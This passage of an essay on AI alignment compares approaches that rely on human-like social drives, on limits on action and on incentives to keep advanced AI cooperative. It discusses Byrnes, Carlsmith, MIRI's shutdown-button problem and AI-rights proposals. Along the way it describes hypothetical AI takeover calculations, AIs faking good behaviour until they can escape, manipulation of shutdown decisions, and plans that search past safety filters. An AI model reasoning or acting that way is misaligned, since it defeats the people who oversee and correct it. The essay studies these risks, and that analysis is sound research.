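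The disagreement is partly about how much of an AI's human-like character survives further learning. Suppose, with invented figures, that each round of learning replaces 5% of whatever shapes the AI's behaviour. After 100 rounds, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the original influence is left. But if a fifth of the new material in each round is character training, the share that comes from human-like character levels off at 20%, so it doesn't have to dwindle to nothing. That share may still not be enough, since an AI might follow its good character only when it has little to lose by doing so.

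One commenter objected that our ancestors evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and that this pressure mostly produced people who really care. He thought he would fail badly if he pretended to care about his friends while exploiting them whenever he could, because people are good at reading each other and keeping two stories straight takes effort. He suggested that AIs under similar scrutiny, perhaps from other AIs, might also end up sincere. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, since we do it whenever we discuss a TV show's plot and then its actors. He said lying wears us out emotionally because we aren't sociopaths. He also said that evolution selected the human reward function itself, while AI programmers normally write one and then train the system on it.

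The same scrutiny could produce sincerity in one kind of system and better acting in another. We can't tell from today's models which to expect, because they are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, and their good behaviour could come from either. Byrnes says he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pre-training, used reinforcement learning from a random start and got a system that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably also be confused if a model went through so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and it still behaved well.

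### Building the drives into a machine

In his notes on building social drives, Byrnes assumes that somebody has already made a ruthless, brain-like AI and asks him what reward function to give it. He would start with sympathy and approval. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval should counteract this by making the AI proud of respecting what people want.

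Byrnes thinks the programmers would have to find the AI's concepts of human emotions among the millions of unlabelled concepts it had learned. They would also have to make sure it applied those concepts when it noticed a person, perhaps by using software that detects faces and speech, and then connect the resulting thoughts to reward. Watching online videos could help the AI develop sympathy, but approval would require conversations with live humans. The programmers could choose whom the AI admired.

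He acknowledges that the AI might care as little about humans as most of us care about bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on their welfare. It might also learn only to seem honest, which is probably easier than learning to be honest because people react to how others come across.

A more basic worry is that shame may depend on the possibility of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines somebody catching him. If an AI were too powerful to take that prospect seriously, S in the inequality above might shrink along with p. But Byrnes also notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and that he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in one's own virtues can survive a huge difference in power, but not automatically.

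People can also change whose approval they imagine. A commenter on the essay about the six intuitions reported replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character. They said that they then began to feel proud of selfish actions, and that the deaths of loved ones have hardly affected them since. This is one anonymous person's account of their own mind, but an AI able to modify itself might use a similar loophole. Byrnes told another commenter that he had "strong concerns" that approval reward wouldn't work in a human-level AI.

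He also describes a dilemma about when to stop teaching. If the programmers keep updating the AI's sense of good and bad from new examples, it will eventually meet situations, such as new technologies, in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will go on changing until its old lessons no longer mean what they used to. He leans towards continuing, partly because human societies already do this.

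Byrnes's favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell us what it found. It would hate being confused and love understanding things, and he hopes it would therefore come to take pride in honesty. He admits modelling it on his own temperament. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it "to fail", and he prefers it only because every alternative he can think of seems worse.

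Developers may not try any of this. A commenter thought they would avoid building frightening systems because these wouldn't sell. Byrnes answered that a clever, badly motivated AI would behave well until it could do something irreversible, and that researchers build impressive systems even without a profit motive.

### Other ways to make an AI care

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look for the important part of human nature in the emotions we share with other mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems identified by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They want to use these systems to give better starting assumptions to an AI that learns what people value by watching them,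 so that it could learn from fewer examples. Without those assumptions, a household robot might serve the family dog for dinner because dog meat is nutritious.

Sarma and Hay don't always make clear whether they want the AI to have these emotions or only to expect them in us. The difference matters because a robot that knows grief hurts could use this knowledge to comfort you or to manipulate you, while a robot with its own rage system would be a new problem. Byrnes clearly wants the AI to have the drives, but he would be much more selective about which ones.

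Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, proposed in 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. A mother is far more capable than her baby, yet the baby's needs largely control what she does. This is a better model of life with a superintelligence than friendship between equals. But Sarma and Hay say the care system is directed especially at an animal's own offspring, so the AI would have to regard all of us as its children. Mothers also overrule their children. Byrnes doesn't mention Hinton, but he discusses proposals for AI to love humanity and says that engineering love is not interestingly different from engineering sympathy and approval.

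Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, object to teaching machines to recognise emotions and perform suitable responses without feeling anything. They think such a system has roughly the skills of a charming sociopath, and that current methods therefore encourage sociopathic behaviour. They propose making AI "artificially vulnerable", so that it has something of its own at stake. USC Dornsife, the college that publicised this line of work, adds that human sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves, whereas AI fears neither pain nor death.

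This proposal seems incomplete. If human sociopaths fear for themselves and still don't care about others, vulnerability can't be enough. The AI would also need something like sympathy reward to connect its own distress with ours. A machine that feared harm to itself would also have a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of the things developers most want to avoid.

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano argued in a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* essay that AI without consciousness will be sociopathic. He means something fairly mechanical by consciousness. His lab studies how information-processing systems come to conclude that they have an inner experience, according to PRISM's *Is Conscious AI Safer Than The Alternative?* Futurism quotes his proposal for a "reverse Turing test", which would check whether a computer can tell if it is talking to a human or another computer.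 Passing would show that a machine had some understanding of how conscious minds interact, but not that it cared about them. Human sociopaths are presumably conscious, so consciousness alone can't make a mind kind. Byrnes's account doesn't require consciousness, although he is unsure whether part of his plan would need the AI itself to feel human-like emotions.

### Tribalism, status and revenge

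Human social drives have also helped to produce much cruelty. One commenter on the ruthless-sociopath essay cited Caesar in Gaul, the Belgian Congo and factory farming, and guessed that between 10% and 90% of people in history had routinely shown callous disregard for others' lives. Byrnes replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath. He described Alice, a retired nurse snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know whether she tortures her daughter out of curiosity, washes the dishes, or comforts her. He predicted that more than 90% of Alices would comfort her. The commenter agreed that people really care about others, but thought that care was usually too weak to compete with other incentives, and noted that many people decide not to look after their own parents.

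Byrnes accepts that an AI could be callous and cruel to humans without being a ruthless sociopath. This is a large concession for anyone hoping human-like drives would make AI safe, because it means avoiding sociopathy is not enough.

Byrnes's remedy is to leave out the worst drives. He thinks the brain circuit behind sympathy and approval also makes us enjoy our enemies' suffering and want to pick fights with them. He would permanently set the AI to see others as friends, so that spite never arose. But we may understand other people's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so an AI that couldn't feel spite might fail to understand it in us. Byrnes suggests that it might need a very small amount of spite, or need it only during training.

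That might deal with revenge, but status-seeking comes from approval reward. Much of tribalism does too by Byrnes's own account, since he says the drive can make nearly everyone proudly adopt a norm "no matter what the norm is" and then punish those who break it. The drive that keeps judges honest in a decent society could also keep people loyal to a society that persecutes others. Letting programmers choose whom the AI admires doesn't remove this problem, because the AI would then be only as good as the people they chose, or might only appear good to them.

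## The view that values decide, however the mind works

Byrnes wants an AI to have social drives because of what those drives would make it want. A simpler view is that we can live with any AI that has the right values, whether or not it learns, forms concepts or feels anything the way we do. The commenter who brought up Hitler leaned toward this view.

The strong form of this view is that an AI will cooperate with us if it wants the same outcomes as we do. The weak form is that it can want almost anything and still cooperate, provided it reliably refuses to do certain things, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

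### Wanting the same outcomes

Like the paperclip machine, an AI could know exactly what people value without caring about it. People who write about AI risk say "the genie knows but doesn't care", a saying Carlsmith repeats.

Two agents that care about the same thing can work together even if they think very differently. A doctor might recognise diseases by remembering past patients, while a program calculates probabilities from test results. If both aim to keep the patient alive, they can settle a disagreement by running another test. But two brothers who think exactly alike may still end up in court if each wants to inherit the family house for himself.

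This view is appealing because an AI that valued every outcome exactly as we do could not gain at our expense. Any outcome it preferred would be one we preferred too, however it worked out the value of each outcome.

But the values have to match completely, and even then the doctor and the program agree only on how good each outcome is, not on which action will bring it about. They might still disagree about the treatment. If the program controlled the pharmacy and was confident in its calculation, its concern for the patient would be a reason to overrule the doctor.

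### Why an AI with perfect goals might still take over

The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover is that power, resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any long-term goal. Ending disease and poverty are long-term goals too. An AI that wanted exactly the future we want would see humans quarrelling and making mistakes, and could expect to do better by taking charge. Carlsmith said in a talk in December 2025 that such an AI still wouldn't let humans shut it down, however well it ruled.

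One reply is that following human instructions might lead to the best outcome about as reliably as taking over would. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers this unlikely if the AI could take over easily by methods it didn't object to. Another reply is that a perfectly benevolent ruler is ideal by definition, since its benevolence would take account of anything we disliked about having a ruler. Carlsmith thinks many of us would still hesitate to install one.

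An AI that shared our values might also value our governing ourselves. This helps less if the AI treats self-government as just another outcome to bring about. It might then seize power now to secure as much human self-government as possible over the next thousand years, as some generals have suspended elections in the name of saving democracy. Ruling this out would require a limit on the AI's actions, namely that it refuse to seize power even for the sake of self-government.

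Making the AI more human wouldn't solve this problem either. Carlsmith answered "Not great" to the question of how we would feel about a human with unlimited power over the universe. He also notes that the standard arguments for why slightly wrong goals would ruin the future also apply to slight differences between two people's values, or between one person's values now and later. He accepts that AIs differ from us far more than we differ from each other, so the worry is greater in their case. Still, anyone who would refuse to give a decent neighbour this much power has a reason to look for ways to make AI safe that don't depend on perfect goals.

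### Refusing certain actions

Carlsmith sorts the motives that bear on an AI takeover into four kinds. Ambition is how much the AI wants the power a takeover would bring. Satisfaction is how happy it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and inhibition is how averse it is to the actions a takeover would require.

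He doesn't give a formula, but a simple one captures the idea. If a takeover would succeed with probability q, the AI attempts it only when

qA − (1 − q)F − I > B,

where A is the value it puts on the power, F the cost of failing, I its inhibition and B the value of its best legitimate option. Suppose A is 10, F is 20, I is 3 and B is 2. With an even chance of success, the left side is −8, so the AI doesn't try. With a 99% chance it is 6.7, so the AI does. If its inhibition were 10 instead of 3, it would refuse even then.

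Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a takeover as having almost no downside for the AI, so that any ambition is enough to motivate one. He thinks this poorly describes AIs of intermediate ability, the ones he most wants to make safe. Developers can lower q by restricting what an AI has access to. They can sometimes lower A too, since an AI that watches other AIs for suspicious behaviour doesn't need to care about the next decade. But businesses will want some AIs to pursue results over years, and those AIs will have some reason to want power. Whether they act on it depends a lot on inhibition, which plays the same role as shame in Byrnes's account but needn't be a human feeling.

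The kind of inhibition Carlsmith has in mind is a limit on action, which differs from a goal even when both concern the same thing. An AI with the goal of minimising lies might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow. An AI that treats lying as off limits considers only whether what it is about to say is a lie. If so, the AI won't say it, even if it foresees that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later.

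An AI that follows instructions could also either resist being shut down or accept it. If it wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, it would have a reason to resist, because it couldn't follow any afterwards. An AI that only checks whether its present action follows its instructions would shut down when told to. If you asked this second AI to make money for you over ten years, it would plan ten years ahead only because the instruction requires it, and it wouldn't want the money for its own sake.

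An AI can cooperate without being completely obedient. In his talk, Carlsmith describes an AI that would act as a conscientious objector. It would refuse to take part in something abhorrent but wouldn't try to stop people from retraining it or switching it off. This is closer to cooperation than doing whatever it is told. He also points out that humans resist death and brainwashing without trying to kill everyone, so there may be other ways for an AI to be safe to live with.

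Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs will tend to pursue a single consistent set of preferences, because anything else leaves them open to pointless losses. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started, but poorer. If this is right, an AI might drop its limits as it became more capable. Carlsmith replies that an agent who refuses to lie can, at any given moment, have perfectly consistent preferences about what it is doing at that moment. He also thinks that these small losses create little pressure to change, since people who want to get ahead usually gain more from a class in public speaking than from making their preferences consistent. This seems right as a reply to the abstract argument, but it may not hold for a limit that loses an AI a lot of money or success.

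### Honesty and schmonesty

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares two hypothetical AIs to test whether an alien concept makes an AI unsafe. The first is safe partly because it refuses to be dishonest, and it has the ordinary human concept of honesty. The second is the same except that it cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept. Schmonesty agrees with honesty in every case that came up in training and testing, and the AI isn't pretending, but the two concepts differ in some other cases.

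It might not, because schmonesty may also agree with honesty in the new cases the AI actually meets. People already rely on something like this with each other. Bob and Sally both care a lot about honesty, but they would disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases. Say you trust Sally to be honest in a situation that is new to both of them. You are somewhat less sure of Bob because his concept differs a little from hers, but you don't have much reason to expect him to lie.

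The example assumes that the first AI's honesty already works as a limit on what it does. The AI doesn't look for technically honest ways to seize power, for instance, or build another AI to lie for it. Carlsmith acknowledges that making honesty work this way may be hard. He argues only that replacing honesty with something slightly different needn't remove the limit.

### Recognising a cat and drawing the most cat-like one

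Image classifiers, programs that say what is in a picture, use somewhat alien concepts. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that the program labels it a school bus, although any person would still see a gorilla. Yet classifiers do reasonably well on new, ordinary pictures. Carlsmith thinks picking out actions that fit an instruction might be similar to picking out pictures that contain cats.

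He contrasts this with producing the most cat-like picture possible. To recognise an unfamiliar cat, your concept of a cat only has to be roughly right. To produce the most cat-like picture, you have to search all possible pictures for the one that best fits your concept, and any flaw in the concept can determine which picture you choose. When he asked ChatGPT for a maximally cat-like picture, it drew a normal cat. But that may not be a fair test, since the picture a program draws when asked may differ from the one that would score highest by its internal concept, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

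An AI that pursues a long-term goal as hard as it can is like someone looking for the most cat-like picture, while an AI that observes a limit is more like someone sorting pictures into cats and non-cats. For example, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing they could say. Carlsmith calls this kind of limit a "filter on the action space".

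Even an AI that did look for the most schmonest action might do something odd without doing anything terrible. Power helps with nearly every long-term goal, but it usually doesn't make what the AI is saying now more honest. This is a good reason to expect mistakes about limits to be less dangerous than mistakes about goals. The reason is weaker when a limit is all that stops the AI from pursuing some other ambition, because even a small gap in the limit may let it do so.

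### From strange behaviour to catastrophe

For these reasons, Carlsmith thinks there is a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. An AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some possible situations, but it doesn't follow that it will do so in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or that it will try to seize power. It might produce gibberish instead, which would be annoying but survivable. He says there are arguments, though underdeveloped ones in his view, that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a worthless future. He hasn't seen a comparable argument that slightly wrong limits on an AI's behaviour would probably lead to a takeover.

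Yudkowsky doesn't expect the errors to be slight, though. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* quotes a comment in which he says the book puts little weight on near misses because current technology is too crude to get that close. He expects some of what the AI wants to look about right in training but to lead to something very different once the AI can pursue it fully. If so, Bob and Sally are a misleading comparison, because they had similar brains and upbringings and we have centuries of experience with people like them. Schmonesty is close to honesty because Carlsmith defined it that way, and nobody knows how close a trained AI's concepts would be to human ones.

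Carlsmith has some evidence on this, since chatbots have behaved fairly well in many situations that their training didn't include. He complains that pessimists learn from failures such as "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed people with its erratic behaviour, but not from the absence of more such failures. A reader of the essay answered that pessimists had never expected weak systems to misbehave much because, as Byrnes argued, a badly motivated AI would behave well until it could get away with something worse. The chatbots' record still counts against the idea that alien concepts fail as soon as anything changes.

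### When every situation is unfamiliar

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would be in extreme situations all the time, because its greater intelligence would give it more options, including technologies it invents. They compare this to food, since almost everything we can eat today would have been extreme to our ancestors.

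They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why. If an objective depends on only some of the things that an agent can change, the agent will often set the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a factory's daily profit is 10 + 0.01w, where w is the number of tonnes of waste it dumps in a river, up to 1,000. Each tonne adds very little profit, but a planner that maximises only profit will still dump all 1,000, because any smaller amount earns less. A limit on dumping would prevent this, as long as the planner recognised everything that counts as dumping.

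Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligence might constantly face unfamiliar situations, but he doesn't think it has to. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no chance to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. In his talk, he compares this to getting to know a human mind running on a computer before trusting it with something important, and not giving it an experimental intelligence drug on the day it starts the job. Developers could also keep checking a random sample of an AI's real work and training on the results, so that the dangerous cases would look just like the ones it was being trained on.

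A member of the audience thought this was too comfortable and asked Carlsmith to consider something like AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems dramatically speed up AI research. In the questioner's example, an AI has just invented a new architecture that works differently from its own. China has stolen the old system, and the company has two months to put a million copies of the new one in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that a fundamentally new kind of AI would be "a great reason to be worried", because safety methods that worked on the old kind might fail. He said he usually imagines progress with roughly today's methods, though he thinks even that could be frightening if it were fast enough. His plan therefore depends on developers having time to test, as well as on the AI's motives.

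### How a planner gets round its own limits

A limit can also fail because the AI is looking for a way past it. If you make an AI averse to lying, it may find a way to take over the world without telling a lie. If you ban that too, it may find the next best plan you didn't think of. This is the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and Carlsmith considers it perhaps the most central worry about his approach. He notes that it would apply even to an AI with ideal human scruples, if it had enough ways to take over.

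In passages from their book's online supplement, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles instead of giving up. A programmer's safeguard is also an obstacle when it makes an objective harder to reach, so a mind that thinks this way will find a way round it. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural" for a highly intelligent mind, and expect attempts to combine corrigibility with high intelligence to damage one or the other.

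An audience member at Carlsmith's talk compared this to the image classifier, which does well on ordinary new pictures partly because nobody is searching for pictures that fool it. A future AI might search through huge numbers of unusual plans. Suppose its filter wrongly passes one bad plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one bad plan gets through is about 1% if the AI considers ten of them, and over 99% if it considers 5,000. Even an AI without malice will tend to pick one of the filter's mistakes if it chooses the most profitable plan that passes and seizing power is very profitable.

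Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to be scared about how an AI's training will generalize. He hopes that developers can block enough of the neighbouring plans, and said it wasn't clear to him that this would be so hard. He is probably right that an instruction such as "don't do anything I would object to", sensibly interpreted, covers far more than a list of banned actions. But the AI's concept of what you would object to also has borderline cases, and a strong enough search will find them.

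Making the limit absolute creates other problems. An AI with an absolute ban on lying might put all its effort into reducing the chance that a sentence counts as a lie from one in a million to one in two million. An AI with several absolute rules would be stuck if every option broke one of them. Carlsmith therefore thinks limits should have a large but finite weight. If the weight is too small, the AI will override the limit when enough is at stake, and if it is too large, the AI will be too cautious to be useful.

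Yudkowsky and Soares became pessimistic partly by working on a small version of the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes an AI with a shutdown button. Until somebody presses it, the AI should maximise U₁, a score for following the user's instructions. Afterwards it should maximise U₂, a score for shutting down cleanly. An AI that maximises only U₁ will try to keep people from pressing the button, because being shut down would lower its score.

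The obvious fix of giving the AI one combined score, equal to U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does, can give the AI a reason to influence whether you press it. If it expects to score 6 by carrying on and 9 by shutting down, it gains 3 by getting you to press the button, perhaps by frightening you. If the numbers are the other way round, it gains 3 by stopping you. Rescaling the scores so that both are 6 would make the AI indifferent only until its expected scores changed. If something went wrong with its work and its expected score for carrying on fell to 4, it would again gain by getting you to press the button.

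MIRI held workshops on this with several mathematicians, and nobody found a really good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory. Carlsmith thinks the research concentrated too much on agents that maximise a consistent score, because he expects corrigibility to work more like a refusal. The failed proposals all involve an AI that compares how well it will score in different futures, so their failure is weak evidence that we can't build an AI that simply never interferes with the button. But such an AI still has to do useful work, and if that work involves planning for results, the button remains an obstacle to some of its plans.

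A reader of the essay doubted that training would instil limits deeply enough. People often follow norms because of how they want to see themselves, much as Byrnes describes, but the reader expected an AI trained mainly to get results to treat its limits as external and direct its best thinking at what lies beyond them. The reader preferred to make keeping humans in control the AI's central goal. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, works on a similar idea. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, Harms wants to train AI to defer to human control as its only objective, with no moral values, because any other goal would give it a reason to resist shutdown. This would remove the conflict between the AI's goal and its limits. It would also rule out conscientious objection, since an AI that wanted only to defer would have no reason of its own to refuse a monstrous order.

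Limits might also weaken over time. Another questioner argued that a corrigible AI lets people change its values, including in ways that make it less corrigible, but an incorrigible AI won't let anyone change it back, so given enough time every AI should end up incorrigible. Carlsmith answered that people would have to apply at least as much pressure in the other direction, with corrigible AIs helping to make the next generation corrigible too. This could work if each generation is reliable enough to help with the next, but a single bad generation might be impossible to undo.

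### Relying on motives we don't understand

Carlsmith still sees risks in alien motives. They make an AI harder to predict, and they make it harder to rule out that the AI is only pretending to have limits. He calls it "extremely scary" to rely on powerful AIs whose strange drives nobody understands well, and says we should try very hard to avoid doing so. He would use AIs of intermediate ability, under restrictions, to help find a better way of building superintelligence.

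Carlsmith also wants an AI to reason about philosophical questions in a human-like way, and he thinks this likeness is important enough to discuss separately in the next essay in the series, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

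## The view that cooperation needs incentives, not likeness or shared values

One of the four motives in Carlsmith's account of takeover is how satisfied an AI is with its best legitimate option. Some economists, lawyers and game theorists think that improving this option could be the main way to keep the peace. People buy bread from bakers whose hopes and beliefs they know nothing about, because both sides do better by trading than by robbing each other. An AI that thinks very differently from us and doesn't share our aims might cooperate for the same reason, as long as cooperating served its aims better than the alternatives.

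### Choosing robots as you would choose a country

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). When he asked his undergraduates what kind of robots they would want, most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that robots having the right values was very important. Hanson thinks both groups missed something, and he compares the question to choosing a new country if you had to leave your own. You would want a place where you could earn a living, buy what you like cheaply and not worry much about theft or violence. You wouldn't look for a country whose people were short and sickly, and you probably wouldn't compare how nations answer surveys about values.

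While robots are roughly as capable as people, Hanson would want them to be productive and law-abiding. He compares our position once they are vastly more capable to that of retirees living abroad, who have few skills to sell but own savings that the law protects. He thinks this could go well if the same law protected us and kept the peace among the robots, presumably because a robot that let others rob us would have to worry about its own property. But a legal system can protect its members from each other and still leave outsiders exposed, as when American settlers, who had courts and land titles, took Native American land.

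*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that Hanson is right that one kind of shared value is of little use. If you and I each want pleasure for ourselves, sharing that value doesn't help either of us much. But people who want an AI to share our values mean that it should want good things for us. Trading with the whole world economy is very useful, but it would be far better if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. So even if law is enough for peace, shared values could still be worth a great deal.

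### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Game theorists study the choice between trading and robbing with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to cooperate or defect. You get these points:

| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who care only about their own points therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

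Many people don't really feel the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because they have some sympathy for the other prisoner. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky removes that sympathy. Huge numbers of people have a fatal disease, and humanity can get the cure only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which wants the same substance to make paperclips. The payoffs are human lives for us and paperclips for it. Most of us would gladly cheat it to save more people, and it would as gladly cheat us. If the two sides can still cooperate, then cooperation doesn't depend on sympathy or shared goals.

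It can survive if the players expect to meet again, as Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton explained in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another one, and that your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever. If you always cooperate, you can expect

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

If you defect now, you get 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

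5 + w/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when w, the probability that the players meet again, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two players with nothing in common can therefore keep cooperating at or above that probability.

If the partner is more forgiving, the chance of another round, w, must be higher for steady cooperation to pay. "Tit for tat", the strategy that won Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, you could defect once and cooperate in the next round, scoring 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Defecting this way pays if w is below two thirds.

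None of this requires the players to think alike, or to think at all. Axelrod and Hamilton applied the model to bacteria, which can respond to their neighbours without a brain.

### A bird that leads people to honey

The greater honeyguide, an African bird, cooperates with humans despite having a very different mind. It eats beeswax but has trouble getting into an occupied bees' nest. Honey-hunters can open a nest with smoke and axes but have trouble finding one. The bird calls to the hunters and leads them to a nest, flying ahead from tree to tree. They take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind.

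In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues tested the call that Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique use to attract honeyguides, a trill followed by a grunt. When the researchers played recordings of this call in the bush, a honeyguide guided them about two times in three, compared with one in three when they played other human or animal sounds. With the call, the overall chance that a bird would show them a nest rose from about one in six to just over half.

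In the table of cases, the honeyguide belongs in the cell for minds unlike ours that cooperate, which was hard to fill. It shares no language with the hunters, and there is no reason to think it would feel guilty about misleading them. But cooperation is easy here because the hunters mainly want honey and the bird wants wax, so neither can gain much by cheating. The example shows that two minds can cooperate without similar concepts when their aims fit together, but it doesn't show what happens when one of them could take everything.

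### When one side could take everything

Retaliation works only if the victim is still around to retaliate, and a successful takeover ends the game. Suppose that peace is worth 3 a round to an AI and that each round has a 0.9 probability of leading to another. Peace is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. Suppose also that a takeover is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An AI that succeeds with probability q prefers peace only while

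100q < 30,

or while its chance of success is below 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative, but the threshold always depends on how much the AI gets from peace compared with what it would get from a takeover. This is Carlsmith's inequality without any inhibition, and with no penalty for failure except losing the benefits of peace.

An AI like this could cooperate for years and then attack, with no change in its values, because it had become more capable and q had risen from 0.1 to 0.5. People who want to rely on incentives therefore need to keep q low or make peace worth more.

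### Letting AIs own property and sign contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law gives an AI very little to gain from peace. A company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. The company has a strong reason to do so if a replacement would share 80% of the company's goals instead of 40%. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and humans who realise that have a reason to attack even sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack or ignore the other, with the payoffs above multiplied by a thousand. Threatening the AI with punishment barely helps, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

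One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be switched off arbitrarily, but Salib and Goldstein think this is too fragile. In their model, if humans attack or exploit an AI that doesn't fight back, they get 5,000 and the AI gets nothing. If humans gave up 1,500 of this to protect the AI, it would do better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000. Humans would keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no split would work, because giving the AI even 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep honouring the right, since they would have to give up more the more generous it was. If the AI were growing stronger, humans would have a reason to break their word while they could still win.

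Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Without courts, a sale is another prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer and seller would each like to keep both the goods and the money. Courts change the payoffs so that both do better by keeping the bargain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, somebody who cheats an honest partner ends up with 2 instead of 5, and the partner gets 2 instead of 0.

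No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the loser wouldn't survive to sue. But courts could enforce billions of smaller bargains, such as computing power in return for a cancer drug, and whoever started a war would lose all future bargains. If an AI owned property, courts could also fine it, which could deter it from breaking other laws.

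The comparison between trade and war seems too favourable to trade. It sets the enormous long-run value of trade against a share of the limited wealth that exists today. But an AI that won a war could keep producing wealth, so it would lose only what humans would have contributed and would gain everything they owned. If we ignore the risk that the AI would lose, trade protects us only while our future work is worth more to it than our land, power stations and computers.

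Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that humans will have nothing left to sell. Even if an AI is better than people at every job, it may still gain by hiring them for the jobs where its advantage is smallest. For example, an AI that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would earn more by paying someone $30 an hour to check deliveries than by checking them itself. This argument holds as long as the AI's time is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, a person who worked no faster than the copy would have to accept less than $5 an hour.

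The argument covers only AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk by attacking. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people. Proponents of the argument think the moderate range is very wide and that AIs within it will be the dominant kind for some time, which would make the proposal useful even if it eventually stopped working.

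Giving AIs rights might also make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one, a worry that *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers. It answers that human rights conflict all the time and that courts could balance an AI's rights against ours in the same way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives the example of hate-speech laws, which limit free speech. It adds that the more a legal system takes account of what AIs want, the more reason they have to work within it. Balancing rights in court could plausibly work for disputes that can wait for a judge, but an AI might do irreversible damage before the hearing.

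*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and would give AIs a right to modify themselves and protection from any interference they hadn't agreed to. Developers couldn't correct an AI against its will, so this proposal is incompatible with corrigibility.

### Cheaper bargains

Developers can offer an AI something it wants without new laws, and some unintended desires take few resources to satisfy. Suppose training has left an AI wanting high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could promise it a nearly perfect score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. The AI would then have little to gain from a takeover. If it can get 0.99 of the most it could want through peace, it would prefer a takeover only if the chance of success were above 99%, compared with 30% in the earlier example.

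This calculation assumes that the AI trusts the developers. If it thinks they have only a 50% chance of keeping their promise, the threshold falls to about 50%. Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants. When someone tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, it mostly denied having any preferences of its own. That may be true, or the model may have learned that developers dislike hearing about such preferences.

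Satisfying an AI's easily met desires could make things worse if it also had a desire that was hard to satisfy. An AI that no longer had to worry about its scores could concentrate on gaining power, much as well-fed citizens who hate their government have more energy to organise a revolt. It might also stop trying hard at its work.

Another kind of deal would suit a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over and expects developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals. It might admit what it wants in return for a modest share of future resources, because its alternative is a gamble it would probably lose.

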